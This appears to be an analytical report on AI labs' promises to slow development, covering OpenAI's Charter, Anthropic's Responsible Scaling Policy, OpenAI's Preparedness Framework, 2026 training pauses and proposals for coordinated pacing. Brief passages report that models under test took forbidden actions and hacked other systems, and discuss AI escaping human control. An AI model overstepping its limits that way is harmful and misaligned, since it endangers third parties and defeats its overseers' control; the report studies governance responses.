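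In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

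This promise applies to a developer that is behind, but it could help the leader be careful. Suppose the leader is two months ahead of OpenAI and five months ahead of everyone else. If OpenAI drops out, the leader can spend up to five months on safety work, instead of two, and still finish first.

The trigger is vague. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but it doesn't define "value-aligned" or say who decides whether the conditions are met. It is also unclear what it means for a rival to come close "before we do". Suppose OpenAI and a careful rival each have a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI must stop if the rival only has to pass 50 percent, but can carry on if the rival must also be more likely to finish first. On the first reading, if the rival had made the same promise, each company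 would have to stop and help the other.

The duty is also vague, because OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements". Assistance could mean anything from giving advice to handing over most of its computing power. The Charter has no clause releasing OpenAI from the duty, but OpenAI could avoid it by denying that a rival shared its values. OpenAI also wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, which is hard to combine with helping a rival win.

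According to the summary in Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors*, one essay argues that the clause already applies and OpenAI should yield to Anthropic, because Anthropic's culture and training methods make it the careful project the Charter describes. But Anthropic would also need a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and OpenAI would presumably decide whether that condition was met.

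OpenAI has since moved away from the promise. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it described the clause as "assisting other organizations to advance safety" instead of racing them. It left the promise out of the new principles it published in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside, though the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June. Also in April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the only solution was "for no one to have the ring". Anyone who believes that has a reason not to help a single project win, even a careful one, so a leading developer would be unwise to count on OpenAI's help.

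### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted AI models into safety levels loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level required protections against theft and misuse. A model reached the third level if, for example, it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the safety requirements for their level.

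That promise depended on how dangerous Anthropic's own models were. According to a footnote, other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too, because that excuse could start a "race to the bottom".

By May 2025, Anthropic had added an exception to its commitments. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required the company to act as though a model had crossed a danger threshold if it couldn't show that the model was safely below it, and to pause training if its security wasn't good enough. But in a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did so, it would publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

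Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

The change matters most for AI that could dramatically speed up AI research. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy such a model without at least enough security to stop a state from stealing it. No AI company is thought to have that level of security, so the promise could have forced a long pause. Version 3.0 instead recommends roughly the same level of security for the industry. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all its important development work, test its models' alignment and publish reports on the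 risks.

### Slowing down only with a lead

Anthropic kept two promises to delay in version 3.0, and both depend on its competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

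The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. A third clause, about copying a rival's better safety measures when they are affordable, doesn't require delay.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace a large team of leading researchers in a field such as weapons development or AI, or greatly speed up their work. For AI research, Anthropic's test in version 3.0 was whether the model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic didn't define "soon" or "significant lead".

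Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, must also approve it. Anthropic must get an outside review if it withholds important information about a highly capable model from the public. The reviewer can criticise the decision in public but can't block it.

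Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, with the promise about the company's lead unchanged. Anthropic now also states that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations, which commits it only to considering a pause. It clarified that the threshold for automated research would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up its research but overall progress stayed constant because other sources of progress had slowed.

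That leaves much to judgement. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed doesn't establish whether the company has crossed its threshold. The estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, Tech Trenches reports, and covers only well-specified tasks, whereas the threshold concerns overall progress compared with 2018–2024. Even if Anthropic has crossed it, the first promise applies only if no competitor is close behind.

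### Was the change justified?

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as telling TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

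This is the familiar argument that a careful leader may lose its lead to a careless rival. But Anthropic weakened the promise because of what rivals might do later, and admitted that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

The old promise was also getting closer to taking effect. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the company's two thresholds for automated AI research, but that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult". If a model had crossed that threshold, the company would have had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own, and at the higher threshold it would have needed protection against theft by states.

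According to thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe that it broke its commitments. Some have concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) worries that other developers will use the policy change as an excuse, but thinks that honesty is better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep.

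Anthropic had warned from the start that it would update the policy, and its board had the power to do so. In that sense it changed a promise rather than breaking one. But that distinction doesn't much help people who relied on the promise, such as an employee who joined because of it. Anthropic's later promises are also weaker, because the board can rewrite those too. GovAI is right, though, that a false promise could do more harm. A rival that slowed down because it trusted Anthropic to pause would be worse off if it learned only at the end of the race that Anthropic would not.

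### OpenAI's danger levels and the exception for rivals

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it set two danger levels for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying a model at the High level, which could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm. For a model at the Critical level, which could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, it also needs safeguards during development.

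For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown weaknesses in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level. OpenAI tightened security and paused some work before making a final judgement. A promise tied to a danger level can therefore affect what a company does even while it is unsure whether a model has reached that level, provided the company treats doubt as a reason for caution.

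The 2025 framework also contains an exception that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and must announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

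These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2025 footnote, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The condition about overall risk is also weaker if several companies use it. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 5 percent risk of disaster, and each other company that relaxes its safeguards adds 1 percentage point. Each can argue that its own contribution is small, but five such companies would double the risk to 10 percent.

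OpenAI may not keep this exception. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the original thresholds. In November, OpenAI added in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release. It also said it was willing to pause training or hold back a model that needs more safety work. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. Altman is a member of that board, so the committee is less independent of the company than an outside regulator would be.

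### Which promises would bind in a close race

Each promise an AI company makes about its own speed depends on the company being ahead, seeing others slow down, or reaching a certain level of danger.

| Promise | When it binds | In a close race |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down if ahead | The company has a clear lead | It doesn't bind |
| Slow down if others do | All the relevant rivals are careful, and the company can tell | It binds only if the rivals are already careful or everyone moves together |
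| Slow down at a danger level | The company's model reaches that level | It binds, unless there is an exception for careless rivals |

A promise a company makes to slow down if it is ahead is the easiest to keep, because it lapses before the company would lose first place. For the same reason, it may add little to what a prudent leader would do anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, a leader that cares only about profit sometimes pauses until its rival catches up. The promise is still useful if it makes an otherwise careless leader explain why it isn't slowing down. But with American companies only weeks or months apart, each could truthfully deny having a significant lead, and none would have to slow down.

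Promises to slow down if others do have a different weakness. If two companies each promise to match the other's precautions, they keep their promises whether both are careful or both are careless. These are the two equilibria of the assurance game, and the promises alone don't move the companies from the careless one to the careful one. One company has to take precautions first, or both have to start on an agreed date.

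The number of rivals also matters. Suppose Anthropic has five competitors and is 90 percent sure that each is careful. If its doubts about them are independent, it can be only 59 percent sure that all five are, which is hardly strong evidence. Anthropic made a slowdown pledge that applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches criticized it more harshly, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept" because one rival would always refuse. That is a good objection to requiring everyone to join, but a company could answer it by naming the few rivals close enough to overtake it and promising to slow down if they do.

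Neither of Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay covers a close race with a careless competitor, which is among the most dangerous situations in the models. The first promise doesn't apply if a competitor is close behind, and the second doesn't apply if any competitor that is close to a highly capable model is careless or secretive. Anthropic remains free to pause in such a race but has not promised to.

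Only a promise tied to a danger level would require a company to slow down in that situation, and the company could lose its lead by keeping it. For example, a leader two months ahead that needed six months to meet its safety requirements would end up four months behind if its rival kept going. So a company has the most reason to rewrite such a promise just before it takes effect, unless its rivals have made the same promise and it can see them keeping it.

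A promise to stop at a certain level of danger also has to define that level. On 30 November 2026, according to Tech Trenches, OpenAI said that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every leading developer to make the same commitment. This would be the most demanding promise, since a company might have to give up superintelligence permanently. But OpenAI set no threshold, timeline or enforcement body, so a rival could not tell when OpenAI was bound to stop.

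## What AI developers did when they slowed down in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back models or stopped some training in 2026, usually for a few weeks. Some of these pauses followed an incident, while others were voluntary. A company that has just lost control of a model may have to stop anyway to find the fault, so its pause is weak evidence of how it would use a lead. A delay that a company chooses before anything has gone wrong is better evidence, but its strength still depends on whether the company was ahead, whether it gave up anything valuable, whether outsiders could check, and whether its rivals slowed down too.

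### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic planned to release its model Mythos in February 2026 but kept it from the general public until June. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei cited this delay in October when he defended his "race to the top". According to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), Anthropic used the four months to build protection against misuse. Amodei also said he worried less about losing business to copies of Anthropic's models than about copies that had the dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

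If Amodei is right that Anthropic lost much of a lead of several months by waiting, the delay was the largest sacrifice either company made in 2026. But Anthropic gave up sales and publicity more than progress, since a company can keep working on the successor to a model it hasn't released. Outsiders could see from April that Mythos existed and wasn't on general sale, but only Anthropic knows whether it would otherwise have released the model in February.

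The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the decisions Amodei listed in his defence, including the Mythos delay, cost the company a lot. He also thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations, some not obvious to the public, forced Anthropic to decide as it did. If the delay was one of those cases, it is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do when free to choose.

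### Pauses after incidents

From July onwards, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta reported that models being tested had taken actions their developers hadn't planned or had forbidden, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

OpenAI responded in August by pausing some of its training for two weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In the post *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) aimed at deployment and had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also installed tools that alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pause the activity if nobody can resolve the alert in that time.

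About two weeks after OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause seems to have been partial. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes it as covering certain cybersecurity evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Both companies brought in METR to review the incidents, but such a review doesn't verify that training has stopped.

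The two pauses probably overlapped, so each company lost less ground to the other than it would have by pausing alone. Neither had to trust the other, because each was responding to its own incidents. Some people in the industry credited the employees' petition for a way to slow development, which both companies had endorsed. Nolan quotes one of them, a pseudonymous commentator thought to work at OpenAI, as adding, "Next time let's do it proactively". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions.

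OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models again in September after another incident, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI had released the new models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol by 19 November, so the pause had probably ended, at least in part, within about eight weeks.

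A few days after that pause began, OpenAI also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and attributes it to safety concerns among OpenAI's own researchers, who had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. The decision was partly forced and partly chosen. The summer's incidents had given OpenAI ample warning, but it acted on a fault it had found before the public could use the model. Reuters had reported that the release was due in October, so OpenAI's customers waited at most seven weeks longer for a new flagship.

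### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced several limits on Anthropic's work, and some news reports confused them with one another.

| Measure | What has to wait | What continues | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The first stage of training for the next frontier model | Other research, and sales of current models | At least six weeks, from November to January |
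| Waiting period | Using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable | Safety research with the new model, and all research with older ones | 14 days for each model |
| Limits on release | General release of new frontier models, and full use of one model by staff | Testing and limited use inside the company | Until the safeguards are good enough |

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, says the six weeks apply to the release as well, but the passage he quotes from Amodei gives no release date. In it, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would hold back general release until it had better classifiers (programs that detect attempts at misuse). Anthropic had found that the existing ones weren't good enough for more capable models.

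Amodei said the purpose of delaying pretraining was to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. He said that no incident, or credible worry about one, had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. The delay was therefore precautionary, though Anthropic had just had a summer of incidents and had good reason to expect more.

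Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 employees, including some senior team leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of other technical employees to this work. It has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before adopting a major new training method, it also plans to assess whether the method is safe and whether people can monitor the result.

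The transfers could slow Anthropic down more than the later start does. The hundred people transferred are only about 2 percent of its roughly 5,300 staff, but most come from the teams that make its models more capable. If they stay in their new jobs, the effect will last well beyond January.

### The same delay in the prospectus

Anthropic disclosed a delay on 26 October, in the prospectus for its initial public offering. According to Tech Trenches, the company told investors that it had "recently" chosen to put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". NDTV wrote that Anthropic had paused training, which is misleading because Anthropic had delayed starting a run rather than interrupting one.

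"More than a month" is consistent with "at least six weeks", so these are probably the same delay. If so, Anthropic decided on it at least five weeks before Amodei's essay. The stated purpose in October was to protect weights and intellectual property from theft, and by 30 November it was also to improve alignment. A company has a strong commercial reason to guard its most valuable property whether or not it cares about anyone else's safety, so the alignment work is better evidence that Anthropic was using the time for the public's benefit. However, that work appears only in the later account.

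The tone also changed. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. In the essay, Amodei presented the delay as a higher standard of safety. Both can be true, since a six-week delay can cost shareholders money and still benefit everyone else. The prospectus is better evidence that the delay is real, because a company can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus.

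In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety. As he reads it, the company would admit independent evaluators on its own but would slow down further only if the whole industry did. He also finds that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A month later, Amodei called full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company". The two positions are compatible if Anthropic means to automate most of the work and keep people in charge of the rest. But a company whose business depends on automating AI research has a strong incentive to keep any waiting period short.

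Anthropic also told investors that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The 14-day rule addresses that risk and goes a little further than Mowshowitz expected from the prospectus, because Anthropic adopted it without waiting for anyone else.

### What the delay cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". The median lead on Epoch AI's index is only slightly longer, so a company that delayed its next model by that much could lose most of a typical lead.

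The financial cost of a delay is probably small for a company of Anthropic's size. Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would raise revenue by 10 percent, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $0.8 billion. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. The cost would be much higher if customers left for a better model and didn't come back.

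A delay can also put a developer's lead at risk without making anyone much safer. If the AI Futures Project is right that this delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, Anthropic risked most of a typical commercial lead for very little extra time before those capabilities arrive. The security and alignment work could still make the delay worthwhile, depending on what Anthropic manages to fix by January.

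### Who could check

As Tech Trenches complains, outsiders can't check the training delay because they never saw the original schedule. Anthropic also decides when the security and alignment work is good enough. The 14-day rule is even harder to check. It delays capability research but not safety research, and the company decides how to classify experiments, many of which serve both purposes. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei doesn't say that anyone will check the 14-day wait or publish a record of which projects used the new model.

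Outside evaluators could check whether Anthropic has postponed a training run. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Mowshowitz thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully kept its promise of such access, because both have trade secrets to protect. Tech Trenches reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But a training run's start date is much less sensitive than its method, so Anthropic could let an evaluator confirm the original and new dates without revealing anything a rival could use.

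Limits on release are easier to see, because anyone can find out whether a model is on sale. But an outsider can't tell whether a company held a model back because of its standards or because the model wasn't ready.

### What rivals did

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts other outlets' work. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", so Google may soon face the danger that Anthropic's waiting period is meant to reduce.

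OpenAI had also caught up with Anthropic, or nearly so. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, reports that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index and was three points behind on Artificial Analysis'. The Chinese model Qwen4 Max appeared at about the same time. Anthropic was therefore only narrowly ahead when it announced the delay, so the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that depends on a significant lead probably did not require it to delay.

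All these releases came before 30 November, and the developers must have started work on the models well before that. The releases therefore show how close Anthropic's rivals were, but not how they responded to the announcement. OpenAI published an essay on the same day in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become, but they gave no threshold or date. No rival seems to have announced a matching delay in the first few days, though that is too little time for a company to change its training plans.

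Rivals have been more willing to match Anthropic's openness. OpenAI made the same promise about evaluators in September. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November it also published figures on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, had improved during pretraining. OpenAI asked other developers to publish theirs and suggested using the measure to pace development. Companies that could follow each other's progress this way would find it easier to agree on a speed and notice a breach, though publishing the figures wouldn't slow anyone down by itself.

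### Users and investors

As Rojas notes, users had little reason to react to the delay because the models they were already using remained available. Anthropic's growth had slowed to 45 percent over the third quarter, but that quarter ended two months before the announcement. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models, several of which users disliked, and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Early users of Gemini 4 Neon were very positive about it. If Anthropic loses customers because of the delay, it will probably lose them months later, when its next model would otherwise have been on sale.

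Investors seemed to welcome the news. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November and closed at $106.45, according to WPXI. One day's share price is not enough evidence to conclude that the delay cost the company nothing, as a critic might, or that markets reward caution, as a supporter might.

- The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and were extremely volatile. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion on its first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, a fall of about 35 percent. AI shares in general had also been falling sharply.
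- The company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading on 30 November, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy. The shares were up about 7 percent in the morning, so more than half of the rise came later in the day.
- Investors had been able to read about the delay in the prospectus since 26 October. A share price should react mainly to what investors didn't already know, such as the 14-day rule or Amodei's proposals for new laws.

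### The episodes compared

The answers to the four questions differ from one episode to the next, and several rest on the company's word.

| Episode | What prompted it | Was the company ahead? | Cost | Could outsiders check? | Did rivals do the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | Its own judgement | Yes, by several months, according to Amodei | Much of that lead, according to Amodei | They could see the limited release, but not the original plan | No clear case |
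| OpenAI pauses training, August | An incident | At or near the front | Two weeks of some training | Hardly | Anthropic did, after its own incidents |
| Anthropic pauses training, August | Incidents | Near the front | Several weeks of some training | Hardly | OpenAI did, after its own incident |
| OpenAI pauses training, September | An incident | Near the front | Probably less than eight weeks | Hardly | No clear case |
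| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Its researchers' concerns | Near the front | One release, replaced within seven weeks | They could see that it wasn't released | No clear case |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | Its own judgement | Narrowly | At least six weeks of pretraining | Only through the prospectus and evaluators | Not in the first few days |

The incidents proved that a leading company can stop some of its most valuable work at short notice, even while it prepares to sell shares. But a profit-seeking company would also stop if its models were breaking into other companies' systems, since it could face lawsuits and lose customers. Mythos and the November delay are closer to the hopeful case, in which a leader gives up part of its lead for safety. Both come from Anthropic, though, so they can't show that leaders in general would do this. Anthropic also delayed by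 months when it thought it was months ahead and by weeks when it was barely ahead, as one would expect if a company's caution depends on its lead.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Some critics think Anthropic has done far too little. Häggström (2026) mainly criticizes the 14-day rule in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that AI will take six more generations to escape human control once it begins improving itself. Waiting 14 days each time would delay disaster by 84 days. Waiting 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier developer, would delay it by 12 to 18 months. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait until his competitors have to. In his view, anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

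The figure of 84 days may even be too high, because Anthropic can keep improving its next model with older ones while it waits. But the rule also gives people time to study a new model before it helps build another, and they might find a reason to wait longer. Two weeks is a short time for such a study. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to estimate how fast its development was going, though studying a single model is a different task.

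Häggström supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), a position the writer Scott Alexander has argued against. Amodei considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". Besides his arguments about authoritarian states and AI's benefits, he believes AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed this. He also denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely or how he would find out if he was wrong.

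Others see the announcement as marketing. Tech Trenches lists Anthropic's warnings beside its product launches and fundraising, and finds that they have always come close together this year. Amodei's September essay appeared ten days before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, and his November essay eleven days after the shares began trading. But this timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic had so much news that autumn. Between the essays, it also filed its prospectus and released new versions of Fable and Mythos. Of the 80 days between the essays, 69 were within eleven days of at least one of these four events, so an essay published on a random date would probably have looked just as suspicious.

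Amodei answered a similar attack in October, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin contrasted Anthropic's cautious image with its actions, including deals for $500 billion of computing power. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei listed costly decisions such as the Mythos delay and pointed out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for any of them. He is right, and Tech Trenches admits that it can't prove anyone planned the timing. But a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know if Anthropic really delayed its training, not what its motives were, and Anthropic could answer that question by letting an evaluator publish the dates.

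Mowshowitz would also like Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included every relevant developer. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states, but Amodei might still oppose it because he wants AI's benefits or thinks safe development is possible. His answer would show how much of his unwillingness to stop is due to competition.

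## Proposals for slowing down together

A company that delays a model alone, as Anthropic did, bears all the losses from the delay, while its rivals' models can still cause a disaster. Most of the 2026 proposals would have several companies or countries slow down at once. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) names five conditions that make such cooperation easier, and each corresponds to a number in the two-player games described at the start.

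Let p be the chance, in one company's opinion, that its rival will be careful. The company gets R if both are careful, S if only it is careful, T if only it races and P if both race. It does better by being careful when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

With R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, p has to be above 50 percent. The last column shows how far this threshold falls if one of the payoffs improves by 0.5.

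| Condition | What it means for the company | Effect in the formula | Trust then needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | It expects its rival to be careful | Higher p | still 50% |
| Shared upside | It gains a lot if both are careful | Higher R | 40% |
| Low exposure | It loses little if it is careful and its rival races | Higher S | 33% |
| Low advantage | It gains little by racing against a careful rival | Lower T | 40% |
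| Shared downside | It does badly if both race | Lower P | 33% |

If T is greater than R, as in the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of trust is enough.

### What the companies' employees asked for

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, but didn't ask anyone to do so yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the statement later passed 1,200 signatories, and that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it.

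Many signatories have power over research, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. But their personal comments show that they want different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and called for coordination to slow it. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, The Decoder reports. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive.

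John Schulman of Thinking Machines valued the statement for creating "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something and also knows that the others know it. This can matter a great deal in an assurance game, where mistrust alone can cause a race. The statement gives each company some evidence of what the others want, but the employees wrote their comments in a personal capacity, and signing didn't commit them to using the tools. The statement improves trust a little but doesn't change the four payoffs.

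### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's plan of September 2026 has three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He considers the evaluators key to verifying any promise about pace. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether a company trains and deploys its models as it claims, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model.

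If evaluators reveal a broken promise within weeks, the company that cheats gains less and its rival loses less, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In the example above, if the cheat's payoff (T) falls to 1.5 and its rival's (S) rises to 0.5, a company needs to be only 25 percent confident that its rival will keep its promise, down from 50 percent. But this works only if the evaluators can report a broken promise to someone outside the company. An evaluator who reports in confidence to the company's management may make the company safer, but gives its rivals no evidence that it is keeping its promise.

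Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike bank supervisors, who have legal authority, AI evaluators so far must be invited by the companies, which also want to protect their trade secrets. They could still check a promise about speed if the companies let them confirm training dates and the amount of computing power used.

### The antitrust problem

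Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less or delay their products, because customers are harmed when companies don't compete. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to release nothing before June, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel, even if its purpose was safety. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. ABC News reported that Altman said publicly that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

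They can both be right, because they may have different agreements in mind. Companies can probably adopt the same safety tests and publish the results without much legal risk. An agreement about speed is riskier, but it would do more to reduce the advantage of racing. A law limiting speed would avoid the legal risk, since companies that obey it haven't made a deal with one another. Laws take time, so Amodei wants companies to work on voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

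### Five principles for a law

In November, Amodei outlined a law that would apply to every company at or near the frontier. The table follows the summary in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| Principle | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess a new frontier model when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it, and they disclose serious incidents |
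| Testing and audits | A government agency or a licensed third party tests models, and the authorities can block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators get nearly an employee's access |
| Waiting period | Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency can extend the wait |
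| Capability thresholds | The authorities can block a model that reaches a given level of capability without matching safety and security |

Among American companies, such a law would reduce how much a careful company loses by waiting, because its rivals would have to wait too. It would also reduce how much a careless company gains by hurrying.

The waiting period is the only one of the five that directly limits speed. Lifland estimates that if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement in models, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they are much lower than Häggström's 12 to 18 months, probably in large part because he counts the whole wait as lost time.

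Lifland supports the rule but wants a longer wait. Anthropic may also lengthen its 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

### Judging safety or counting chips

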